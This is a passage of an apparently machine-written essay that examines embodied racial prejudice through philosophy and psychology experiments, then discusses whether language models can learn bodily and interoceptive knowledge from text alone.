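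If bodily discomfort plays a part in prejudice, argument alone won't remove that prejudice. Rump reports that near people of colour he doesn't know, he has sometimes found himself moving to the far edge of a pavement, or looking at his watch when he had no need to know the time. As soon as he notices, he recognises the behaviour as prejudiced and irrational, so he doesn't need an argument to convince him. Yet telling himself to stop has little effect, just as it does for people who bite their nails.

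Rump rejects the idea that such reactions lie entirely outside reason, and that people are therefore no more responsible for them than for a congenital heart defect. The argument draws on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Husserl called an expectation "motivated" when a person's past experience gives it weight. A table seen from one side could have ten legs, but nothing in most people's lives leads them to expect that, and they would be surprised if it did. They expect four legs without reasoning their way to it, but the expectation is more than a physical event like light striking the eye, because it is about something and can turn out to be wrong.

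On this account, the woman tenses because a lifetime of mostly white surroundings and threatening images of Black men has led her to expect danger. Her fear is real but unjustified, and a critic can point out where the expectation came from and how badly it fits the man beside her. Because experience produced the fear, different experience can change it, so Rump concludes that people are responsible for such reactions.

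I would be easy to accept the first half of that conclusion and resist the second.

 

A fear of flying can be irrational without being anyone's fault. Rump shows that a bodily reaction can be mistaken, but a person is responsible for it only if they could have done something about it, and people can plausibly change such reactions only over months or years. The woman is more clearly responsible for whether she keeps avoiding Black men than for the first jump in her heart rate.

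Rump also applies the argument to a killing in Omaha in 2020. During a protest, a white bar owner who had shown and fired a gun killed a Black man who had jumped on him, apparently to seize it. The prosecutor at first declined to bring charges, stressing that nobody had heard the owner use a racial slur and that the owner said he had feared for his life. He later called for a grand jury to review the case. Rump replies that racism can be present without slurs, and that even genuine fear can be unjustified. But the owner, whom others had knocked to the ground, may have been afraid for reasons unconnected with race, so Rump's reply shows only that the prosecutor's two points couldn't settle the matter.

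The elevator example has the same difficulty. Members of Yancy's audiences have suggested that the woman might be afraid of elevators, or blind, or trying very hard not to seem prejudiced, and Yancy grants that these are possible. Rump answers that for a Black man who has been through many such encounters, and has heard other Black people describe theirs, racism is the motivated explanation and the others are empty possibilities, like the ten-legged table. This experience makes the suspicion reasonable and is good evidence of a pattern, but it can't establish what one woman felt on one occasion, because a claustrophobic stranger might move in exactly the same way.

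The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an earlier account of such reactions in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), arguing that aversion to a group can survive in habit and feeling after people's explicit beliefs about it have changed. *Towards a phenomenology of racial embodiment* (Alcoff, 1999) suggests how these habits work. It uses the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea of the "habitual body", the default position that a body takes up in familiar activities such as driving or typing. Alcoff thinks people fall into race-conscious postures in a similar way, and that these affect how close they stand, how they shake hands and what tone of voice they use. She denies that this makes racism a natural by-product of the human need to sort what we see. In her view, people learn which differences to notice from a society that already ranks those differences.

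Embodied prejudice that survives a change of belief may appear as an involuntary thought as well as a tight stomach. Tim Wise, a white anti-racist activist whose story Yancy retells, boarded a plane in 2003 and saw two Black pilots in the cockpit. He thought, "Oh my God, can these guys fly this plane?" He says that what he knew to be true was of little help. Rump's division between the discursive and the bodily is therefore probably too sharp.

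### How small avoidances add up

Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic, a philosopher at Roskilde University in Denmark, uses the term "interaction discomfort" for the unease people feel when they deal with members of groups they see as unlike their own, whether in race, gender, class, dialect, disability or general appearance. *Against comfort* (Munch-Jurisic, 2020) explains how many moments such as an averted gaze can amount to discrimination, even though a single one does little harm.

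According to Munch-Jurisic, people who are getting on well unconsciously coordinate their gestures, and even their breathing and heartbeats, which makes them feel better. They find this easier with people who share their background, and may not know why conversation with others takes more effort. She imagines three white men interviewing a young Black man for a job. The interviewers seem uncomfortable, he notices and becomes nervous, and the interview goes worse for reasons that have nothing to do with his ability.

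Munch-Jurisic cites a study of hiring, by Lauren Rivera, in which 70 per cent of employers put "cultural fit" above technical qualifications, and suspects that employers judging fit are often judging how comfortable they feel. That is plausible, but Rivera's figure measures what employers say they value, and "fit" could also include things that matter to the work, such as a willingness to share tasks.

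Most of the advantages that Munch-Jurisic has in mind come before the interview. For example, somebody helps a teenager with a university application, or invites a junior colleague for coffee and mentions a vacancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a career depends on receiving five such favours. If an insider has a 60 per cent chance of each and an outsider has a 50 per cent chance, the insider will receive all five about 8 per cent of the time ($0.6^5$) and the outsider about 3 per cent ($0.5^5$). Nobody would notice the difference in a single invitation, but the insider is about two and a half times as likely to succeed. This calculation treats the favours as independent, but in reality one often leads to another, which would probably widen the gap.

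Avoiding discomfort also harms some people more than others. A manager who never has coffee with people unlike himself loses very little. Munch-Jurisic quotes a Black man who keeps his hands visible in shops, watches his tone and leaves extra space around himself on trains. He says the effort sometimes keeps him at home. If he stays there, he misses opportunities that people like the manager control.

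### Threat responses and the timing of a heartbeat

These accounts rely largely on testimony, which is good evidence of what the targets of prejudice experience but weaker evidence of what happens inside the people who react to them. Experimenters have tried to measure those reactions directly. *The Right to Feel Comfortable* (Munch-Jurisic, 2020) describes a study in which people whose scores on an implicit bias test favoured white people tended to be less comfortable and friendly with a Black interviewer than with a white one. The signs of discomfort included speech errors, hesitations and where people placed a rolling chair. This behaviour is close to what Yancy describes, but the study doesn't show whether a bodily signal caused it.

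In experiments published in 2001, Jim Blascovich, Wendy Berry Mendes and colleagues recorded the cardiovascular responses of people working with a partner from a stigmatised group, and found a pattern that they associated with threat. People who reported more contact with Black people had a weaker threat response to Black partners. However, the measure can't show what people found threatening. They might fear the partner, or they might fear saying something that sounds racist, which is compatible with a strong wish to treat the partner well.

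A racing heart during an encounter could also be only an effect of prejudice, not a cause. In *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes*, Azevedo, Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) tested whether signals from the heart affect biased behaviour. Pressure sensors called baroreceptors, in the heart and nearby arteries, fire most strongly during and just after systole, when the heart pushes blood out. They are quietest during diastole, between beats. The researchers timed pictures to one phase or the other so that they could vary the signal from heart to brain without making anybody feel more aroused.

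In their first study, 30 people saw the face of a Black or white man, followed by a handgun or a tool that they had to identify quickly. When the face appeared at systole, they identified guns better after a Black face (*d* = 0.92) and tools better after a white face (*d* = 1.54). At diastole, the race of the face made no reliable difference. At systole, participants were more biased towards the answer that fitted the stereotype, but they were no worse overall at telling guns from tools.

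In the second study, also of 30 people, participants saw a man for a fifth of a second on each trial and had to decide whether to "shoot" him. He held either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men at systole (*d* = 0.55) but not at diastole (*d* = 0.08). Contrary to the team's prediction, the timing made no difference when the men were armed. The researchers suggest this was because participants were already close to perfect on those trials and because a gun is threatening no matter who holds it.

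Each participant saw pictures at both phases of the heartbeat, so differences in belief or upbringing can't explain the result, as they could in a comparison between prejudiced and unprejudiced people. But the samples were small, and the p-value for the effect in the shooting task (*p* = 0.027) was only moderately below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bitter-drink experiment on moral judgement also had a small sample, and its effect size, initially above 1, almost disappeared in larger studies. The shooting task itself gives uneven results. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a study with high statistical power, found no racial difference in decisions about unarmed men, but participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men.

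If the heartbeat effect is real, the heartbeat's signal seems to have strengthened an association between Black men and danger that the participants had already learned. The signal seems to have had no racial content of its own, since the heart beats in the same way whoever is in the picture. In a third study by Azevedo and colleagues, which tested the positive stereotype of Black people as athletic, the timing of the heartbeat had no comparable effect.

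Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2012) tried to weaken bodily arousal with propranolol, a drug that slows the heart. White volunteers who took it had lower implicit racial bias than those who took a placebo, but the drug had no effect on their explicit prejudice. This fits the idea that implicit bias and explicit prejudice can vary independently. The study is weaker evidence about the heart than the timing experiments are, because propranolol also acts in the brain and could reduce bias there even if the slower pulse had no effect.

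### What do implicit tests measure?

Terbeck's team used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words. If someone sorts faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words, the difference counts as bias. Psychologists disagree about how well the test works. *The Right to Feel Comfortable* notes doubts about whether it can accurately measure an individual's bias and about how far implicit bias predicts discriminatory behaviour. Munch-Jurisic replies that the wider research uses many other measures, which she considers robust.

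Another dispute concerns the word "implicit", which many people take to mean unconscious. Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022) argues that 30 years of research have produced no evidence that people act in a biased way without being aware of it. It proposes defining implicit bias as the effect on behaviour of associations, stereotypes or attitudes that come to mind automatically. Gawronski (2022) also defines bias by behaviour, but without reference to anything in the mind, arguing that mixing the two leads to circular explanations. If a researcher defines bias as a hidden attitude, and the only evidence for the attitude is the biased behaviour, the attitude can't explain the behaviour.

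The account of embodied prejudice requires only that a person's reaction doesn't change as soon as their belief does. It doesn't depend on the stronger claim about unconsciousness, since Rump notices himself edging across the pavement and the woman in the elevator can presumably feel her stomach. The dispute about unconsciousness matters more for the experiments, because a fast key press may reflect a stereotype that somebody knows about without feeling any discomfort. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* explains that the weapon task separates automatic associations from deliberate control. In Azevedo's study, the heartbeat affected only the automatic associations, which aren't the same as unease. None of these tests measures the whole sequence Yancy describes, from a learned expectation through a bodily signal to a person stepping away.

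### Discomfort as an alarm

People can also feel uncomfortable because they realise they have treated someone badly. Munch-Jurisic uses the term "awareness discomfort" for the unease that people with egalitarian beliefs feel when they discover their own biases. When Rump catches himself looking at his watch, he may feel both kinds of discomfort within a few seconds.

Some writers want more of this second kind of discomfort. *Contortions & Disorientation*, a philosopher's post on the blog It's Her Factory, argues that if powerful institutions exist to keep you comfortable, "then justice requires your discomfort". Its author, a senior white woman in philosophy, applies this to herself. Educators in a related tradition hold that students learn little about injustice from lessons that never unsettle them. Sceptics answer that people who feel accused tend to defend themselves, so confronting them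 can make them less willing to change.

Yancy met such a response when he lectured about the elevator example to a mostly white class. A white student called out "Bullshit!" and said she wouldn't react to a Black man that way. Yancy thinks she was protecting her sense of herself as a good person. He acknowledges that an angry objection may still be valid, and she was partly objecting to a general claim that he says he never made. Her anger could have come from guilt, a feeling that he had accused her unfairly, or both.

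The experimental evidence is mixed, but it gives the sceptics less support than they might expect. According to *The Right to Feel Comfortable*, research has found that serious accusations, such as calling someone a racist, can provoke denial and resistance. Yet in a 2006 study by Alexander Czopp and colleagues, people who felt uncomfortable after a confrontation also made fewer stereotyped inferences and later reported less prejudiced attitudes. In a 2018 study by Kimberly Chaney and Diana Sanchez, people who had been confronted said they thought about the episode more and tried harder to suppress biased behaviour. Those self-reports could partly reflect a wish to look better after being confronted. The reduction in stereotyped inferences is harder to explain that way, although someone who only wants to avoid another confrontation may also behave better.

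In *How to tackle discomfort when confronting implicit biases*, Munch-Jurisic (2020) suggests why the same treatment can have opposite effects. A raw feeling doesn't come with an explanation, so people interpret it using their situation and the concepts they have, and they may get it wrong. Someone who feels irritable in a morning meeting may blame a colleague for missing a deadline when the cause is hunger. A student who feels hot during a lecture on racism may conclude that she has something to put right, or that the lecturer has insulted her.

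Part of Munch-Jurisic's remedy in *Against comfort* is to give people words for their discomfort. Interviewers who know about interaction discomfort can ask whether a candidate feels wrong for the job or only unfamiliar. The nervous candidate can consider that the tension may not reflect his own inadequacy. She cites studies in which students with exam anxiety scored higher when they learned to see their arousal as the body coping with a challenge. But someone who has just learned the term "interaction discomfort" might blame bias for every awkward conversation with a Black colleague, including one in which the colleague was rude. She accepts that not every uncomfortable interaction has political significance, and that nobody can always determine which ones do.

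People can still test an interpretation, like a moral judgement, by changing details of the case. Suppose the mechanic had a foreign accent and was at the table when the three siblings planned to sell their mother's car. The younger sister's stomach might have tightened because of the lie or because of the accent. She could ask whether she would feel as uneasy if a man who spoke like her brothers had made the same proposal. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so she might answer wrongly, but the question at least directs her attention to the plan.

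### Changing the reaction itself

An interviewer who interprets her discomfort better may stop it from deciding who gets a job, but she will probably feel it again with the next candidate. Rump and Munch-Jurisic both think that people need different experiences as well as different ideas. Rump recommends being physically present, because a politician who attends a public meeting in a Black neighbourhood is open to reasons that she would miss by reading a summary of residents' views. Munch-Jurisic goes further and argues that people with power over jobs and education have a duty to seek out interactions that make them uncomfortable.

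Much of the evidence for this comes from research on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in the 1950s. According to this hypothesis, hostility between groups declines when their members meet under good conditions and share an identity that makes the old division less important. The United States Army is a common example, because being a soldier can matter more there than being Black or white. Munch-Jurisic reports that recent meta-analyses support the hypothesis, and that children who attend integrated schools tend to be more at ease with people of other races as adults. But bad encounters can make hostility and avoidance worse. People who expect an encounter to be unpleasant also often stay away, so voluntary contact may not reach those who most need it.

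The philosopher Tommie Shelby objects that such policies may ask Black people to endure more hostility so that white people can improve. Munch-Jurisic responds that the duty of minorities applies only in formal settings, such as schools and workplaces, and only where those in charge have ruled out open racism. She measures success by access to opportunities, not by whether everyone comes to feel comfortable. By this measure, hiring a gay man counts as a success even if the employer's aversion to gay people never goes away.

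An interviewer can act well despite bodily discomfort, but she needs to know which feelings to override. Her stomach may tighten when a Black candidate walks in, and again an hour later when she notices that she has marked him down for "fit" and can't name anything he did wrong. The first reaction could bring prejudice into her decision, while the second could help her notice it. The two may feel exactly alike, so she has to work out what caused each one before she decides whether to trust it.

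## How much of bodily experience can be learned from words?

The interviewer whose stomach tightened twice in one afternoon might write about it that evening. She would probably mention the second time, when she realised she had marked a man down though he had done nothing wrong. The first lasted only a moment, and she may not have noticed it or may prefer to forget it. Language models learn about bodily reactions from accounts like hers. Together, such accounts teach a model a good deal about which feelings are pleasant, how strong they are and what causes them, but less about how a body moves. Models also often fail to use this knowledge unless asked to.

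### Why words might be enough

When people write about a feeling, they usually also describe what set it off and what it led them to do. In a novel, for example, a man might read a letter, put it down and leave his breakfast. Someone who had never lost their appetite could learn from thousands of such passages that bad news takes it away, that fear does too, and that it usually comes back. Even a passage that doesn't mention a feeling can help, because a reader who knows many similar stories may guess it from what somebody does.

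*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) turns this idea into a testable prediction. If the way people use words reflects what they see, touch and feel, a fairly simple statistical method should be able to recover that information from word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. "Nausea" and "seasick" have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts.

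Text even covers some things that people don't notice about themselves, because other people sometimes write about them. Nobody feels the pressure sensors near the heart fire, but physiologists have measured them and published the results. The woman who clutched her purse in an elevator with Yancy may never write about it, but Yancy did.

### What writers leave out

People write mainly about what they notice and think is worth mentioning. They mention a pounding heart far more readily than a steady one, and hardly anyone describes how their weight moves forward as they get up from a chair. They also leave out reactions that embarrass them. A model trained only on such accounts might describe dramatic reactions well but give poor estimates of how common faint ones are.

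Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, suggest two explanations for models' weak knowledge of movement. One is that people describe their movements less often than other aspects of experience. The other is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, whereas people can learn a fair amount about something like colour through language.

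Physiologists can't fill every gap, because they mostly describe what happens on average. Suppose a juror's stomach tightens during a witness's evidence and she votes to convict. The court records the verdict, but nobody records the tightening. From records of many trials, a model might learn that jurors distrust a certain kind of witness, but it couldn't easily tell whether the cause was unease, prejudice or the evidence. Text is therefore least informative about how particular unnoticed reactions are connected to particular decisions, and a model would need that information to learn what bodily signals do.

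### The octopus argument

A more radical objection is that no amount of text would be enough. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued this in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the word "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

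Language pairs form, such as marks or sounds, with meaning. The octopus has access only to form, so it can learn only patterns in form. It might learn that "nausea" goes with "boat" and "vomit", and that those words go with others, without ever connecting any of them to an actual stomach.

In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) adds that even people don't find meaning in the text alone. In one of her examples, a woman wonders aloud whether to take her umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. He says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take it, and he objects that he didn't say that. She inferred the advice from common sense and her idea of what he was trying to do. Bender also thinks it is misleading to compare models with children, who learn language by interacting with other people.

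Defenders of text-only training can reply that the octopus overheard only one pair of islanders, whereas a modern model has read about bears, weapons and emergencies and would probably give passable advice. Bender could accept this and say that the model has only learned more patterns. Such advice would show that patterns in form can be very useful, but not that the model knows what a bear is.

Another reply is that the relations between words can mirror relations in the world. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues that recovered some of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. A model could learn that orange lies between red and yellow without seeing any of them, and could likewise learn that dread is closer to anxiety than to grief. If all the relations it learned matched the human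 ones, it is hard to say what errors the missing connection to bodily sensation would cause. Bender would answer that even perfect knowledge of these relations isn't about anything for a system that has nothing else.

Defenders can also point out that the leading models now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, as well as from text. Xu and colleagues accept that the ratings could bring in knowledge from outside language, but they expect the effect to be small, because training on ratings usually penalises a model for moving too far from what it learned by predicting text.

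Much of this dispute is about what counts as understanding. For moral judgement, it is often enough to ask whether a model can tell who will suffer, how badly and why. Someone could agree with Bender about meaning and still expect a model to do this well. We need evidence to find out how well, because we can't work that out from the octopus argument.

### People who lack a sense or a feeling

People born blind learn about colour without seeing it, so they are a natural test of what language can convey. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which blind people's colour concepts resembled those of sighted people. But knowing how colours relate to one another is different from knowing the colours of particular things. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny in which blind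 adults had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour.

The blind adults in that study did much better on the animals' size, shape and texture than on their colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe, so blind people should have known most about colour if they mainly remembered what others had told them. They seem instead to have inferred an animal's features from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is black. An experience that is easy to describe can still be hard to learn about if people seldom describe it or if it can't be inferred from other facts.

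A model has an advantage in learning from words, because it is trained on far more language than any person hears. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. With that much text, even rarely stated facts may appear often enough for a model to learn them.

People with congenital analgesia, a rare condition, have never felt physical pain. Winkielman, Davis and Coulson (2023), in *Moving thoughts*, ask whether such people understand the concept of pain, and whether the estimated 1.1 per cent of British adults who have never felt sexual desire understand lust. One of their colleagues saw no difficulty, arguing that an economist can win a Nobel prize for understanding how factories work without visiting one.

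The colleague's view fits what psychologists call a symbolic account of concepts, in which anger gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. For example, anger is an emotion, injustice can cause it, and it can lead to a fight. Someone who had never been angry could learn all of that. On a grounded account, people partly re-create the state of being angry when they think about anger, so someone who had never been angry would have nothing to re-create.

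Winkielman and colleagues favour a moderate version of the grounded account. They point out that a child can't feel her mother's sadness and that very different events make people sad. Part of what these events share is how sadness feels from inside, such as a lack of energy, and this may help the child group them together. They also cite experiments by Caterina Villani and colleagues in which tracking one's own heart rate interfered with understanding words related to emotion, while squeezing a ball interfered with understanding more concrete words. This suggests that people ordinarily use interoception to understand emotion words, but it doesn't show that they have to, since a person who had never had the feeling might have learned the words another way.

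Winkielman and colleagues think that how much people draw on the body depends on the task, their goals and the time available. If so, people who have never felt pain may understand some aspects of it better than others. They might understand that pain makes people pull away but still misjudge how much a particular burn hurts.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked people born unable to feel pain to judge the pain of others. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words were broadly similar to other people's, though they varied more. They also judged pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim gave no sign of being hurt, they rated the pain lower and found the videos less unpleasant than other people did. The patients still responded to suffering. Those with more emotional empathy judged the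 pain to be greater, and in a later brain-imaging study by the same team, seeing others in pain activated some of the same regions in patients as in other people.

The patients therefore did well when someone had described the injury or shown that it hurt, and less well when they had to infer the pain without those cues. Language models nearly always get the easier version of the task. A user who writes that a man caught his hand in a door has already done much of the work of noticing the injury.

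These comparisons also understate how much language models lack. A woman who can't feel pain can still feel fear, nausea and cold, and she has seen her friends cry. Yang and colleagues make the same point about blind people, who have touch and hearing. Bender also objects on moral grounds. She thinks likening a language model to Deafblind people dehumanises them by comparing them, because of their disability, to something that plainly isn't human. Even without that objection, the evidence shows only that a person can work around the loss of one sense or feeling, not that a system could do without all of them.

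### How well do models know what people sense?

Researchers can test models on bodily knowledge directly, using word ratings that psychologists have collected from people. The largest set is the Lancaster norms, in which 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 English words. They rated how strongly they experienced what each word refers to through six senses, including interoception, and through movements of five parts of the body. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) explains that the interoceptive ratings cover emotional as well as visceral experience, so both "love" and "stomachache" can score highly.

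Xu and colleagues had four models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, rate about 4,442 words in the same way. They added seven ratings that don't ask about a specific sense or movement, such as valence (how good or bad something is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). At first the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do. The change was reasonable, but it meant that the models predicted other people's experience, while the human raters reported their own.

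The team then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general ratings, those not about a specific sense or movement, there was no good evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), also gives the models' correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 means the same ranking of words and 0 means no relation. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the general ratings and 0.57 for the senses and movement, while GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

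The main result, that models do well on abstract things and badly on bodily things, needs qualifying. Valence and arousal counted as non-bodily only because the questions didn't mention a sense or a movement, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that both may relate to bodily states. Models did best on valence, which is how good or bad something feels, with correlations of 0.90 or more for both GPT models. Valence is probably the part of bodily experience that matters most to moral judgement, and text conveys it very well.

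The other qualification concerns interoception. All four successful comparisons for the senses were GPT-4's, and the earlier version of the study lists them as touch, sight, taste and interoception. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a person about internal sensations roughly as well as another person would. But these ratings are coarse. They record how strongly people feel grief in the body, for example, but not whether they feel it in the throat or the chest.

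Models have done worse on a finer question. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) examined how beauty and arousal relate to particular bodily sensations, and found that models differed substantially from the average person. It argues that internal sensations are hard to acquire from language, even language produced by many people with bodies. It also raises the less fundamental possibility that good data has not yet accumulated because methods of measuring interoception are fairly new. If so, the gap could shrink as scientists publish more.

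### Does it help to see?

GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, was trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings most closely connected with sight, and that the strength of this connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains. The same analysis of Gemini and PaLM gave 26 per cent. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

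Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between text models and versions of the same models to which developers had added vision. They tested several such pairs among 30 models, the newest from 2024, on their benchmark of more than 1,700 items. On its 1,400 multiple-choice questions, the versions with vision scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 86 per cent for people. It did much worse than people on visual questions, scoring 60 per cent to their 85. On questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92 per cent and people scored 88, but the people were seven graduate students, so the model's small lead means little.

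The questions help to explain why a system that cannot taste did better on taste than on sight. The taste questions covered things like which food is least likely to be bitter, which people write about all the time. Many of the visual questions were about what happens when somebody folds a rectangle or rotates a digit. One was about whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Almost nobody has written that down, because anyone can find out by trying it. The result fits the idea that people leave out of text what they can easily check for themselves, though poor spatial reasoning could also explain much of it.

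The multiple-choice questions didn't cover interoception, which appears only in the benchmark's other task. That task tests whether a model represents a word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite, and it includes some words for hunger and fullness. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best with 72 per cent. Models often treated "sugarless", for example, as closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because the first two words look alike. This task is a weak test of what a chatbot knows about hunger.

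### Knowledge that models don't use

A model may have learned about a feeling without including it in its answers. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than those in the earlier studies. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked it for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each noun. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotion and internal states, social matters, and purely verbal associations.

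People who had already done the same task answered very consistently. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 in how often each word led to each category. No model's correlation with people was higher than 0.37. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models did no better, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, found nearly the same gap, with correlations of 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

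The way the answers were sorted doesn't seem to explain the result. When people re-sorted the answers of three models, the correlation changed by only 0.014 on average. The difference in language may have had a small effect, because the nouns in the first experiment came from a German study and the models worked with English translations.

The same models did much better when asked about feelings directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated limit of 0.89. Larger models did perform better on this task. Two small models from Google's Gemma family also had features in their internal activity that tracked these dimensions. Strengthening a feature linked to internal states made the model mention such states more often.

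Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more text and larger models probably won't close the gap, because training a model to predict words leads it to rely on verbal associations. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. The people in the original studies also answered in words, so the missing content can be expressed in words. A model that perfectly predicted what those people would write would have matched them. Current models may fall short because of the later training that turns them into assistants, rather than because of a limit on what text contains.

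*The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared stories people wrote for 1,000 Reddit prompts with stories from 19 models, released up to early 2025, for the same prompts. It measured the sensory language in each story using the Lancaster norms and a similar list. Every model differed from people on at least 10 of the 12 measures, though the differences were fairly small. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most measures. One of them began a story with a chipped mug and rain on the window. Most models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less sensory language than people. For the same prompt, Phi 4 began with a narrator who has a knack for noticing peculiar things.

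A lack of sensory information doesn't seem to be the main reason. Hicke and colleagues tested whether a simple statistical program could predict a story's sensory content from the internal activity of five mostly older models. The program explained between 30 and 60 per cent of the variation for most senses, but at most 17 per cent for torso movements.

The researchers then examined a public dataset from Anthropic that developers can use in reinforcement learning. It contains 44,848 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The rejected replies contained more sensory language on eight of the 12 measures. Most of the models that avoided sensory language avoided the kinds most common in rejected replies, so they may have learned that assistants shouldn't use such language. However, this is only a correlation, and the Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Many developers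 also don't disclose whether they used this dataset. A better test would compare the same models before and after the later stages of training.

Interoception was an exception, as the preferred replies contained more interoceptive language than the rejected ones. The preference may have been for warmth rather than for mentions of bodily sensations, because the measure counts emotion words, and one of its high-scoring examples was a sentence about the capacity to love others. Still, if training on these preferences changed how often models mention internal states, it should have made them do so more. It therefore doesn't easily explain why the models in *The Grounding Gap* mentioned them too little, and the cause remains unclear.

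The difference between having knowledge and using it could matter a good deal in practice. If asked, a chatbot might say that the mother would feel humiliated when she learned how her children had sold her car. But that knowledge is of little help to the children if they ask only about the paperwork and the chatbot never mentions how she would feel.

### Why a match in ratings isn't a bodily signal

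Text conveys well whether an experience is good or bad, how intense it is, what usually causes it, and everyday facts about tastes and textures. It gives a model a rough idea of which experiences people feel inside the body, but possibly a poor one of where and how they feel them. It is worse at conveying movement and posture, which people know by doing, and worst at conveying reactions nobody noticed at the time.

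Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that a model knew about feelings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this almost incidentally in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, extra training on people's sensory and movement ratings for English words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of concepts and the human one rose from 0.192 before the training to 0.724 after it.

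The model hadn't simply memorised the answers, because its match for English words still rose to 0.577 when the researchers trained it on Dutch ratings instead. But the improvement depended heavily on the form of the task. Training on similar material in a question-and-answer format hardly helped the model to rate words, and on interoception it was no better than before. The training gave the model no sensory input, only more of people's ratings of sensory experience. Matching those ratings therefore isn't enough to give a model a bodily signal, since that would mean that ratings for a few thousand words had created one.

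The Lancaster norms are also public, so any recent model could have been trained on the ratings it is tested against. The study that produced the Chinese norms used simple word embeddings partly to avoid this problem.

A bodily signal can change what a person does, as when the younger sister's tight stomach made her put off the decision. A model can correctly rate "dread" as a strongly bodily word without becoming more cautious when it reads about something dreadful. Similarly, the patients who couldn't feel pain could judge an injury from a description much as other people did, but they were less disturbed than others when they watched someone get hurt without crying out.

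## Can there be moral judgement without a feeling body?

Whether a thinker with no feelings could make a moral judgement depends on what a moral judgement is, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries. Most people would accept that a man who has never felt pain makes a moral judgement when he says it is wrong to shut somebody's hand in a door, but he still has other feelings to draw on.

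The siblings' plan for the car can serve as a test case. The younger sister has a second brother, who listens to the plan without comment. When she asks him later, he says it is obviously wrong because it uses a lie to take a decision away from their mother. He can say which changes would make it acceptable, and he spots a flaw in his sister's account of the problem. But he feels no unease or guilt, has no wish to stop the sale, and signs the papers. Philosophers would call him an amoralist, someone who knows what is wrong and doesn't care. If he really judges the plan to be wrong, a person can make a moral judgement without any feeling.

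### Judgement as feeling

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume wrote that his readers could examine every fact about a deliberate murder and not find its wrongness until they turned to their own feeling of disapproval. He also argued that moral judgements must involve something besides belief, because they move people to act and beliefs alone don't.

Philosophers who follow Hume in this are called sentimentalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes two of their claims. The first is that feelings explain why people think, for example, that a neighbour has done something wrong. The second is that the thought itself is a feeling or a similar attitude, more like wanting to hit a malfunctioning computer than believing that Pluto is a planet. Only the second claim would rule out moral judgement by something that can't feel. If feelings merely cause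 people's moral thoughts, something else might cause the same thoughts in a machine.

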